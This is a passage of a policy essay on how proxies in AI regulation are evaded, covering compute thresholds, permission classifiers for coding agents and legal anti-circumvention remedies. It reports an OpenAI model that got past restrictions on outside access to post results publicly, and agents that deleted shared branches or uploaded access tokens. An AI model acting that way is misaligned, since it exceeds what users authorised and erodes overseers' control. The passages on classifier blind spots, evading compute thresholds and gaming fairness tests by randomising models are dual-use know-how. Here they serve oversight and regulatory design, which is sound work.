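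Pistillo and Villalobos examine how developers could obtain such a model. They consider the AI Act and a 2023 order by President Biden, which required American developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Each technique they describe makes a model more capable without a matching increase in the training compute that regulators count.

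| Technique | What the developer does | Proposed correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further on specialised data | Count this compute once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
| Model reuse | Uses an existing model to help train a new one | Allow for a saving of up to about ten times |
| Model expansion | Enlarges an existing model and continues training | Allow for a saving of 20% to 76% |
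| Extra inference | Spends more computation when the model answers | Take this computation into account as a substitute for training |

Reusing an older model could create a loophole. A developer might train a new model on an older model's answers, using 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the European threshold. If this cut the compute needed by a factor of ten, the new model would be about as capable as one trained from scratch with 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold. Under the proposed correction, a regulator would multiply the new model's compute by ten, which would bring it within the rule.

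Applying the corrections would be difficult because the savings vary so much. If expansion saves a share s of the compute, a regulator can estimate what training from scratch would have needed by dividing the actual compute by 1 − s. For a model that used 6 × 10^24 operations, a saving of 20% gives 7.5 × 10^24, which is under the threshold, while a saving of 76% gives 2.5 × 10^25, which is well over it. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates of the savings come from experiments not designed to measure them. One solution would be to presume the larger saving and let the developer prove a smaller one, since the developer knows most about how it trained the model.

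The 15% rule for fine-tuning is also unreliable when the danger is a narrow skill, such as designing toxins, because the share of compute is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning has improved that skill. Pistillo and Villalobos chose 15% because fine-tuning raises performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it reaches 14.4% of the original compute. But they note that fine-tuning can make a large difference on narrow tasks. All the fine-tuned models in their comparison, including Minerva, which was fine-tuned for mathematics, used less than 10% of the original compute, so the rule would have missed them.

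Extra inference is the hardest loophole to close. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that spending 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on answering can usually replace about 99% of the training compute. A model trained with 10^23 operations might then perform like one trained with 10^25. But every answer needs the extra computation. If an ordinary answer takes 10^15 operations and the developer multiplies this by 1,000, the saving in training is used up after about ten million answers. A popular chatbot could reach that number quickly, so its developer would gain little. Someone who needed only a few thousand answers for a cyberattack would use up very little of that saving.

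Counting inference would also lose one of the threshold's main advantages, which is that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts. The developer may not know how much compute users will later use on each question. The same model could be below a combined threshold for one customer and above it for another.

The AI Act already covers more than the American order did. It counts the "cumulative" compute used in training, which, according to a recital, includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by software). In July 2025 the Commission confirmed this broad approach in guidelines for developers of general-purpose models. Under a rough test in the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with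 1.2 × 10^25 operations, that threshold would be 4 × 10^24.

This threshold is much higher than 15%, but it determines who is responsible for a modified model, whereas Pistillo and Villalobos want to determine whether the model should count as large. The high threshold exempts thousands of companies that make small adjustments, but a company could also make a model considerably more dangerous in one field without taking on any of the developer's duties. Counting fine-tuning does not fully solve the problem of reuse, because a small model can gain a great deal from an older one with relatively little additional compute.

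An early version of California's bill SB 1047 took a more direct approach, covering any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Developers could not have escaped this wording by training more efficiently, but they would have had to predict performance, and they could have disagreed about which tests to use. The final version, which the governor vetoed, instead covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. This had the same weakness as the first chip export rule, because a developer could have escaped by reducing either number. As computing became cheaper, models of the same size would also have fallen below the cost threshold, even if their developers changed nothing.

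Supporters of a compute threshold can fairly reply that it does not need to be perfect. More training compute generally produces a more capable model, and officials can check the figure without understanding how the model works. Most small developers also fall below the threshold. A company competing to build the world's best model will usually want all the compute it can get, so staying below the threshold would put it at a serious disadvantage. Avoiding the threshold is mainly practical for companies content to be slightly behind the leaders. Many of them would use techniques that reduce training compute anyway to save money, and a model that falls below the threshold for that reason is just as dangerous as one whose developer was trying to avoid the law. The Commission can change the threshold or add other indicators as training methods improve, without waiting for a new Act.

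The AI Omnibus relies more heavily on another number, company size. It extends some small-business advantages, such as simpler technical documentation, to companies with fewer than 750 employees and an annual turnover below €150 million. EDRi objects that a company of this size can still sell surveillance systems or systems that discriminate. Company size is a reasonable proxy for the burden of paperwork on a business, but it indicates very little about how the company's software affects people.

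## Rules that judge an AI agent by its tool calls

Unlike a law that covers models above a certain size, permission rules for AI agents determine whether an agent may take a particular action, usually based on the tool call that requests it.

### A convenient proxy, but a loose one

An agent that writes software consists of a language model, which chooses actions, and a program called a harness, which carries them out. To delete a file, for example, the model has to request a tool call, which the harness can record and hold until a person or a classifier approves it. Tool calls are therefore an unusually convenient proxy, because the rule-maker gets a log of everything the agent tried and a chance to stop each action before it does harm.

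However, as *EPISTEME* (2026), a paper on coding agents, points out, a tool call does not show why the agent made it. The same action can also be routine or destructive depending on its target and on what the user authorised:

| Action | Routine if | Destructive if |
|---|---|---|
| Sending code to a repository | It is the team's private repository | It is public and the code is confidential |
| Returning a project's files to their last recorded version | Nothing has changed since | The user has a day's unrecorded work |
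| Cancelling a job on a shared computer | The user named the job | The agent guessed, and the job belongs to someone else |

Sorting tools by type helps only a little, because labels can be wrong and even a correct one, such as "deletes files", does not show whose files they are. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a language model that labelled 100 unfamiliar tools by the kinds of action they perform. All its labels matched the human ones for 69% of the tools, and a more lenient measure, based on the main action, found a match for 90%. The test deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so ordinary ones may be easier to label.

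In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested authorisation separately from the action. They wrote 50 scenarios, each with one fixed operation and four versions of the evidence about who had permitted it. Two versions made the operation lawful and two made it forbidden. For example, an agent may issue a refund while a person's delegation is active, but not after that person has revoked it. A guardrail, which is software that approves or blocks an agent's actions, therefore could not pass by treating all refunds as dangerous.

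The main test had 80 lawful cases and 80 forbidden ones. Qwen3Guard, a guardrail designed to recognise unsafe content, allowed all 80 lawful operations but also 72 of the forbidden ones. This is unsurprising, since a forbidden refund looks the same as a lawful one. Two other systems judged all 160 cases correctly, so a suitable reviewer can use evidence of authorisation when someone sets it out clearly, though users of coding agents seldom do this.

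Jing and colleagues also show why counting blocked operations can mislead. In one run, a reviewer model allowed none of the 80 forbidden operations but completed only ten of the lawful ones. Most of its answers were in a format that the software could not read, so the software blocked those operations. After the researchers fixed the format, the same model completed 71 lawful operations and still allowed no forbidden ones, although it allowed up to six in repeated runs.

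### How auto mode decides

Claude Code originally asked the user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and that people stop paying close attention when they have to approve so many. In auto mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions. Interactive sessions now usually start in auto mode.

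The harm it targets differs from the misuse that biology and cyber safeguards try to prevent, because the user usually means well. Anthropic describes agents that were trying to help but did more than the user wanted, such as deleting shared branches of a project after misreading an instruction, or uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computer cluster.

Auto mode first applies any rules the user or their organisation has written. A deny rule blocks an action, an ask rule makes the software request approval, and an allow rule usually lets the action through.

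It then exempts actions that only read, such as opening a file or searching text, because they change nothing. An agent could still cause harm by finding a password and sending it somewhere, but sending it requires another tool call, which the classifier can review. According to Anthropic, current versions also ask the user the first time the agent's file tools read something outside the project's folders.

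File edits inside the project are exempt too, because the user can review the changes afterwards with version control, software that records successive versions of a project. This exemption avoids delaying the work that a coding agent does most. But version control can't restore work that the agent overwrites before the user has recorded it. The user may also run the new code without reading the changes, so a harmful edit may do damage before anyone reviews it.

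Anthropic has limited this exemption in two ways. Edits to certain protected files go to the classifier, even when an allow rule would approve them. The classifier also checks changes when the agent commits them or pushes them to a repository, and blocks those that would leak secrets once the code runs. It therefore reviews some dangerous edits before they take effect, while ordinary edits remain quick.

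Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. In the March design, the first stage gave a yes or no without reasoning, and Anthropic instructed it to err towards blocking. An action went ahead if the first stage allowed it; otherwise, a second stage looked at the same information and reasoned through it before deciding.

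### Judging the effect and the authorisation

Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge what an action would really do, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier must consider the script's contents. This is much better than matching the text of commands, but the classifier can judge only the effects it can recognise. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes commands that did what the user had asked but also destroyed code or data in ways their text did not reveal. It proposes running a command in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and giving the approver a short report of what changed. In its test, this raised the cost per task from $0.017 to $0.019 and left the typical approval time almost unchanged.

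The classifier must also decide whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised, even if it would serve the user's goal. A request to clean up some branches, for instance, doesn't authorise the agent to delete a whole batch of them.

The classifier makes this judgement from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve its actions. It also removes the results of tool calls, because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. Without these results, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up. Anthropic tried including the explanations and results, but the classifier then did worse on overeager actions. Removing the user's messages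 as well produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

*EPISTEME* instead makes the agent declare what kind of action it intends before the harness will run a command. It reports that this exposed cheating on tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating. The two approaches may be compatible. A declaration gives an auditor something to compare with the action, even if the reviewer who approves the action never reads it.

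Even careful judges can disagree about what a user authorised. In a validation sample in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), humans agreed with 97% of the automated judges' authorisation decisions. In the remaining cases, the automated judge treated the context as permission and the human took a narrower view. A classifier can't avoid every such error, because some cases have no agreed answer.

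### Which presumptions a user can rebut

Several of auto mode's rules are rebuttable presumptions. For example, the classifier presumes that the command `git reset --hard`, which returns a project's files to their last recorded version, would discard unrecorded work. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks for such work before the command runs and shows the classifier the result. Finding none is strong evidence that the command is harmless. This check is automatic and examines the action itself, unlike OpenAI's identity checks for cyber access, which show only who is asking.

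The user's consent can clear most other blocks if the request mentions the dangerous step. For example, "force-push this branch" can clear the block on force-pushing, which overwrites the branch's shared history, but "clean up the repo" can't. An approval covers only one action unless the user says otherwise.

A smaller set of rules, which Anthropic calls hard denies, is conclusive within auto mode, so no message from the user can clear them. By default they cover sending private data to outsiders. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations need to know which kind of rule they are writing, because a developer's own exception can override an ordinary block that the organisation has added to the classifier, but not a centrally set deny rule that applies before the classifier.

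The system relies heavily on user consent. An independent test, *Ajar* (2026), found that auto mode's verdicts depended on whether an instruction came from the user. Anthropic intended this, but it offers limited protection to people who ask for something dangerous without realising it.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic reported these results in March 2026:

| What Anthropic measured | Actions tested | First stage alone | Both stages |
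|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among real calls by its employees | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage would block. It can release an action, whether harmless or dangerous, but it can't catch anything the first stage let through. Adding it could therefore only raise the miss rate or leave it unchanged.

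Adding the second stage cut the share of harmless calls wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. Auto mode hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. With the first stage alone, wrong blocks would reach 20 after about 235 harmless calls on average, compared with about 5,000 with both stages, so auto mode would keep interrupting the long tasks it is meant for.

The false positive rate is fairly precise because Anthropic measured it on 10,000 calls, but the miss rate is not. A rate of 17% on 52 actions means about nine misses. Wilson's formula, a standard method for small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate:

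(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (9/52, or 0.173), n is 52 and z is 1.96. The formula becomes (0.173 + 0.037 ± 0.109) / 1.074, so auto mode might miss roughly 9% to 30% of overeager actions. Halving this range would take about four times as many cases.

The interval also assumes a random sample, but the 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it, so they leave out actions that nobody noticed. The increase from 6.6% to 17% is only five or six actions.

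In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. It might treat approval of an earlier, similar action as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a far higher miss rate of 81% on deliberately ambiguous tasks. They attribute the difference to the workload.

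OpenAI's Codex, a rival coding agent, has a similar reviewer but exempts actions based on where they run. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex runs most actions in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and blocks network access by default. The reviewer checks only requests to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, it checked 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

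This exemption depends on what an action can reach, which is usually harder to get wrong than a judgement about what the action means. But the reviewer sees nothing inside the sandbox, and the agent can still damage files that the sandbox lets it change. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. This does not show that the reviewer is better than auto mode, because the two companies used different test cases. They also found in testing that the reviewer could be misled, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

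### Comparing the classifier with human reviewers

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what would happen without the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Once per session, the software replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no real effect.

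The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode missed, and neither caught the other 110. The testers' refusal rate also fell during sessions, from about 17% of the dangerous commands early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product, through a research vendor, and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to worry about damage, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas most of the misses Anthropic examined in March involved unclear consent. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss. It is good evidence that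 auto mode catches obvious dangers more often than a tired person approving requests, but it doesn't show how auto mode compares with an engineer carefully checking changes to a live system. Anthropic still recommends human review for such high-stakes changes.

The company also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, and takes this as a sign that many approve them out of habit. The figure is weak evidence by itself, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in 1,000 were dangerous.

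Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the study. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is less convincing than the experiment because a model graded the sessions and people may choose manual approval for riskier work.

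### Exemptions that users write for themselves

People who tire of approval requests can write allow-rules, which exempt certain commands. According to Anthropic, 5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had rules that allowed every shell command. Another 43% had rules for interpreters, which are programs that run code in a language such as Python. A rule that allows every Python command in practice permits any command, because Python code can do nearly anything that the user's account can do. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI.

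These users write allow-rules to save time, not to evade a safeguard. Answering 100 requests a day at five seconds each takes more than eight minutes a day, whereas writing an allow-rule takes a few seconds once. The user probably has routine scripts in mind, but the exemption covers whatever the agent runs. Many of these users may not realise how much they have allowed, whereas companies that redesign a product to fit an exemption do so knowingly.

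Auto mode suspends such broad rules, and some others that permit arbitrary code, such as those for running a package manager's scripts. It restores them when the user switches to another mode. This overrides the user's explicit choice but preserves most of what the user wanted, because harmless Python commands still run without an approval request once the classifier has checked them. Anthropic concedes that its list of overly broad rules will never be complete.

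Narrow allow-rules, such as one for running a project's tests, stay in force, and commands that match them skip the classifier. Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can let through a destructive option that its author did not foresee. Users can turn on a setting that suspends all their allow-rules for shell commands, so that nearly every such command goes to the classifier, but they then have to wait for it each time. The wait seems worthwhile on a computer with access to customer data, but perhaps not for a hobby project with a backup.

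### Judging sequences of actions

Some harm comes from a series of actions that each seem acceptable. Suppose a user asks an agent to reduce a company's storage costs. Deleting any one old backup may be sensible, but if the agent keeps deleting them, the company may have no backups left.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model got past restrictions on outside access and published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, as well. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. OpenAI paused access to the model after incidents like this and concluded that checking actions one at a time was no longer enough to tell what the agent was working towards.

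Several weak signs can together justify a block that none of them would justify alone. Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful, and each of five steps is three times as likely to occur in a harmful session as in a harmless one. After one step, the probability of harm is about 0.03%. If the steps are independent, all five multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and the probability rises to about 2.4%. A rule that blocks above 1% would stop the agent only at the fifth step. In practice the steps may share one innocent cause, such as a move to a new database, and so not be independent. The same is true of a security researcher's repeated flags.

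Auto mode already looks beyond single calls to some extent. The classifier treats chained commands as one action and considers earlier tool calls when judging a new one. When an agent delegates work to another agent, the classifier checks the task first, then the second agent's actions as it works, and finally its whole history. The final check comes too late to block anything the second agent has done, but if it finds a problem, the software adds a warning to that agent's report.

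After the pause, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole while the agent is working. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. However, the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, and OpenAI did not publish a catch rate or a false positive rate.

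Timing is therefore an important measure of any monitor of this kind. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes several research systems that score tool calls step by step or as whole sequences. One, ChainWatch, compares the sequence with six stages of an attack. Another project, StepShield, scores monitors partly on how early they detect harm. A monitor that waits has more evidence but can prevent less harm. A permission rule can ease this conflict by treating reversible and irreversible steps differently. In the backup example, the agent could move old backups to a holding folder without approval but would need the user's approval to empty it.

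## Closing a loophole without catching more harmless conduct

The simplest way to close a loophole is to delete the exemption, but people whose conduct is harmless then lose it too. In the example of 1,000 systems that sort job applications, deletion would cost companies with harmless systems €120 million. Seven other remedies are more selective. A drafter would probably try them in roughly this order, because the later ones tend to need more rewriting or give officials more discretion.

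| Remedy | When it fits | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Define the trigger by effect | Outsiders can observe the effect before any harm occurs | Only the company can see the effect |
| Make the exemption depend on evidence | Harmless parties can get the evidence cheaply | Wrongdoers learn to fake it |
| Count linked acts together | People can split a harmful act into small ones | Wrongdoers hide the links |
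| Add an anti-circumvention clause | The drafter can't list every way round the rule | Officials mistake ordinary conduct for avoidance |
| Grade the duties | Harm rises gradually with the proxy | Some duties work only in full |
| Combine proxies | The tests make different mistakes | The tests make the same mistakes |
| Delegate power to update the rule | Technology changes faster than legislation | Officials act late or under pressure |

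### Define the trigger by effect

A company can easily change a product's label, but changing what the product does to people usually means giving up something valuable. A rule triggered by a product's effect is therefore harder for harmful products to avoid, and it doesn't catch harmless ones that merely look similar. Auto mode applies this principle by suspending broad allow-rules because of what they let an agent do.

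The AI Act's ban on real-time remote biometric identification has a trigger of this kind. These systems recognise people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database, and the Act bans their use for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, with limited exceptions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that whether a space is publicly accessible is a question of fact, so the police can't escape the ban just by putting up a sign. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a park inside a gated residence generally counts as public only during its public opening hours. A sign still matters, because an unlocked door doesn't make a space public if a notice restricts entry.

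Exemptions can also depend on effect. The Act bans most emotion recognition at work, so a call centre can't track whether its employees sound angry. The European Commission would allow the same software for personal training if the results don't reach the human resources department and can't influence assessment or promotion. An employer therefore can't avoid the ban just by calling the software a training tool.

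This remedy works best when outsiders can check the effect. Anyone can see whether the park gate is open, but only people at the call centre would know whether a manager looked at the results before promoting someone. A regulator would need access to records, and even those might not show an informal conversation. Judging effects also takes longer than reading a label, which is a serious drawback if a rule covers thousands of products.

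### Ask for evidence that is costly to fake

A drafter can also keep an exemption's scope the same and require better proof that a party qualifies. The most useful evidence is easy for harmless parties to provide and hard for everyone else. An identity check only partly meets this test, because a wrongdoer may have a valid passport.

In the job application example, a company could qualify by having an employee click "approve". Suppose it now had to insert known mistakes into the software's recommendations and show that its reviewers caught most of them. An employee who approved everything would fail. Assume that only 70 of the 700 harmful systems can still switch, and that these pass the test somehow while removing only 10% of their harm. The other 630 comply and prevent 8 units each, so the rule prevents

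630 × 8 + 70 × 1 = 5,110 units

out of a possible 5,600, or 91%. Under the easier condition it prevented 1,190. Weisbach's ratio, adapted to harm, falls from about 4.7 to 1.1.

If the evidence costs €50,000 per system, the stricter condition costs the owners of the 300 harmless systems €15 million, cutting their savings from the exemption from €120 million to €105 million. The condition prevents 3,920 more units of harm, so this cost is about €3,800 per unit. If the rule-maker also counts the extra spending by companies with harmful systems, the cost is about €59,000 per unit.

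Some harmless companies may be unable to produce the evidence, perhaps because they make too few decisions to test their reviewers properly. If 100 of the 300 harmless systems lost the exemption for this reason, the total cost to harmless companies would rise to €50 million, or about €12,800 a unit. A drafter could reduce this cost by letting small companies pool their tests.

Evidence also gets easier to fake as people learn what it involves. Reviewers might come to recognise the planted mistakes and catch only those. Someone other than the company should therefore choose the mistakes and change them often.

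### Count linked acts together

Many thresholds apply to a single act, so people can avoid them by dividing a large act into smaller ones. US banks must check a customer's account or identity before selling certain instruments, such as money orders, for $3,000 or more in cash. Section 5325 of the U.S. Code, printed alongside *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, applies the threshold to a "group of such contemporaneous transactions" as well as to single purchases. A customer who buys two $1,600 money orders together at the same counter therefore needs the check, but may not need it if they buy one on Monday and the other on Thursday.

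A longer period would catch the second buyer, but it would also catch more harmless people. Suppose a law required a report whenever a customer deposited more than $10,000 in cash within a week. A café that banked $2,500 a day would exceed that limit by Friday every week without splitting its deposits.

The same difficulty affects a developer that wants to stop users from dividing a dangerous laboratory protocol into innocent-looking questions. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless questions, and the developer restricts a conversation after any flag, a harmless conversation of 50 questions has a

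1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%

chance of restriction, assuming the errors are independent. The developer would do better to have the classifier judge the questions together, asking whether they add up to a protocol, than to add up separate verdicts.

Counting linked acts together requires knowing which acts are linked. A user with ten accounts can spread the questions among them, and linking the accounts means collecting more information about everybody. The remedy therefore suits a bank, which already knows its customers, much better than a service that people can use anonymously.

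### Ban avoidance itself

Banks in the United States must also report cash transactions above $10,000, a rule meant to expose criminal money. A customer with $18,000 could avoid the report by making two deposits of $9,000, which would take one extra trip to the bank. In 1986 Congress responded by making it a crime to split, or "structure", transactions to escape the report. Under section 5324 of the U.S. Code, a person commits the offence only if they act "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirement. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

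The purpose requirement should protect harmless customers. A jeweller who deposits $9,000 because that was the day's takings commits no offence, nor does a restaurant that keeps its deposits under $10,000 because its insurance covers no more than that in cash on the premises. The requirement also meant that Congress didn't have to foresee every way of dividing a sum.

In practice the protection worked badly. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, seized money under civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property without convicting its owner. In *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reviewed 278 investigations in which the source of the money could be determined, and found that the owners had obtained it legally in 91% of them. ABA Banking Journal's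 *Watchdog* (2017) reports that the auditors found a legal source and no tax violation in 231 cases, and that these owners forfeited $17.3 million, an average of about $75,000 each.

Investigators usually relied on the pattern of deposits and seized the money before questioning the owner. In 54 cases the owner gave a reasonable explanation, and in most of those TIGTA found no sign that anyone had checked it. One reason was that the Department of Justice had encouraged "quick hits", cases that investigators could settle faster than a drug or money-laundering inquiry. So although the law required a purpose, investigators used deposits just under $10,000 as a proxy for it. Owners who feared prosecution had a strong incentive to settle.

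Some of the owners in the audit probably were guilty of structuring. They may have split deposits to avoid a report because they disliked paperwork, for example, which is an offence even if the money was earned legally. But according to the IRS's own procedures, the forfeiture programme was meant to disrupt criminal enterprises, and the deposit pattern was a very imprecise proxy for those.

The IRS says it stopped seizing money in October 2014 in cases based solely on structuring of legal funds, unless there were exceptional circumstances. It later invited about 1,800 owners by letter to ask for their money back, and the Department of Justice (2018) reviewed petitions in 256 court cases. Money Laundering Watch (2017) describes a bill to limit these forfeitures by law. In July 2019 Congress added such a limit to section 5317 of the U.S. Code. A seizure for structuring now requires that the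 money came from an illegal source or was structured to conceal another crime.

Congress kept structuring an offence and narrowed only what the government could do about it. This seems a good compromise, because people still have a reason not to split deposits, while a café owner is much less likely to lose savings over a pattern of deposits. But investigators have to find out where the money came from, and they won't be able to seize some criminal money because they can't trace its origin.

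### Extend the definition to close substitutes

An anti-circumvention clause need not depend on anyone's purpose. The AI Act's ban on biometric identification covers only "real-time" systems, so without such a clause the police could avoid it by programming a camera to wait 30 seconds before matching each face. Article 3(42), in the European Commission's *Article 3*, therefore counts "limited short delays in order to avoid circumvention" as real-time. The European Commission's *Recital 17* explains that minor delays should not provide a way round the rules.

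The police would therefore gain nothing by proving that the 30-second delay served a technical purpose. The clause treats the delayed system the same way as its closest substitute, as Weisbach recommends for taxes, and nobody has to investigate motives.

The Act doesn't define how long a delay must be to count as "significant", and the European Commission wants authorities to assess this case by case. The Commission generally considers a delay significant at least once the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. For example, screening everyone as they enter a concert is real-time identification, but searching the footage after the concert to identify an offender isn't.

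This is a sensible place for the line if the police want to stop someone on the spot, because waiting until the person has gone defeats that purpose. But the guide can be uncertain, for example when a camera is in a busy street. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second will be 84 metres away after a minute. Whether they have left "the place" depends on whether the place is the pavement outside one shop or the whole street. The Commission is similarly vague about an officer who covertly photographs someone with a phone and immediately searches a database, saying that the ban may apply, depending on the circumstances.

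The line is much less effective against other uses. A police force that wants to know who attended a demonstration can wait until everyone has gone home and lose almost nothing by waiting. Giannini and Tas, in Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), argue that later identification may even be more intrusive, because it can draw on more data and time. People may stay away from a demonstration if they fear being identified months later. An anti-circumvention clause can stop people from evading the line, but it can't help when the line itself exempts equally harmful conduct.

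The European Commission describes a clause that combines an objective test with a test of purpose. The Act's definition of biometric categorisation excludes features that are "ancillary" to another commercial service, such as a filter that analyses a shopper's face to show how a product would look on them. To qualify, a feature must, for objective technical reasons, be unusable without the main service, and adding it must not be a means of circumventing the Act. The objective test should settle most cases, so regulators would rarely have to argue about why a company added a feature.

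### Grade the duties

A single threshold gives everyone just above it a strong reason to move just below it. Suppose safety duties cost a developer €10 million if it trains a model with more than 10^25 operations, and nothing otherwise. A developer planning to use 1.1 × 10^25 could avoid the duties by cutting its compute by a little over 9%. If the cut reduced the model's value by €3 million, the developer would save €7 million overall.

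Now suppose the duties come in five steps of €2 million each, at 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 times 10^25 operations. The same developer has passed three of them and pays €6 million. Dropping below 10^25 would save only €2 million and still cost €3 million in lost value, so it has no reason to shrink the model.

But under grading, a developer using 0.7 × 10^25 operations pays €2 million instead of nothing, even if its model is harmless. The developer at 1.1 × 10^25 also has fewer duties than if it had stayed above a single threshold. Grading is therefore most useful when many companies are close to the line and harm rises gradually with the proxy. It suits testing and reporting, which a developer can do more or less thoroughly, better than security, where partial protection against theft may be worth very little if a thief can use the unprotected part.

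The AI Act's rules on biometric identification are graded to some extent, because a system that escapes the real-time ban still counts as high-risk and its users have duties. According to Verfassungsblog, when a national law permits real-time identification, the police normally need authorisation beforehand, and in urgent cases must request it within 24 hours. For later identification, they can request it up to 48 hours after use even without urgency, and they need no authorisation to identify a potential suspect. The police therefore have lighter duties when they wait, although if Giannini and Tas are right, the harm may be no smaller.

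### Combine proxies

Suppose two tests each wrongly flag 10% of harmless cases and miss 10% of harmful ones, and their errors are independent. If the rule restricts a case only when both tests flag it, it wrongly restricts 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of harmless cases. But both tests flag only 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of harmful cases, so the rule misses 19%. If one flag is enough, the rule wrongly restricts 19% of harmless cases and misses 1% of harmful ones.

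The two error rates add up to 20% in each case, as they do for one test alone. Combining the tests lets the drafter choose which error to reduce, and that can be worth a great deal when harmless cases are far more common. For a million cases, of which 1,000 are harmful, the results are:

| Rule | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 900 | 99,900 | 0.9% |
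| Both tests must flag | 810 | 9,990 | 7.5% |
| Either test may flag | 990 | 189,810 | 0.5% |

Requiring both flags spares about 90,000 harmless people but lets 90 more harmful cases through. This is a good tradeoff when the misuse is mild, but a very bad one when it could cause an epidemic.

Two tests rarely make independent mistakes, especially if both look for the same thing, such as technical vocabulary. For two tests with the same error rate e, the chance that both are wrong about a case is

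e² + r × e × (1 − e)

where r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0 and e is 10%, the result is 1%. If r is 0.5, it is 5.5%, so requiring both flags gives 5.5% false positives and 14.5% misses. If r is 1, the tests always make the same mistakes, and using both is no better than using one. A drafter should therefore measure how often the tests fail on the same cases, separately for harmless and harmful ones.

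Requiring both tests to flag a case is best when neither test is easy to beat, because a wrongdoer needs to defeat only one of them. Nvidia, for example, could escape the first chip export rule by reducing only interconnect speed. If wrongdoers learn to beat one test every time, a rule that requires both flags misses all of them, while a rule that requires a flag from either test misses only the 10% that the other test misses.

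### Requirements that providers can game by randomising

A company may be able to pass several required tests by mixing models that would each fail. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, work out when this is possible. They consider a regulator that can observe a model's behaviour but not its inner workings. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence that ties its earnings to the model's test performance. The regulator wants every compliant provider to find entry profitable and every non-compliant one to stay out.

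Suppose a hiring model must be at least 80% accurate for both men and women. Model A is 95% accurate for men and 70% for women, while model B is 70% accurate for men and 95% for women, so both fail. But if the provider sends each application to A or B with equal probability, accuracy is 82.5% for both groups, and the combination passes although the provider has improved neither model.

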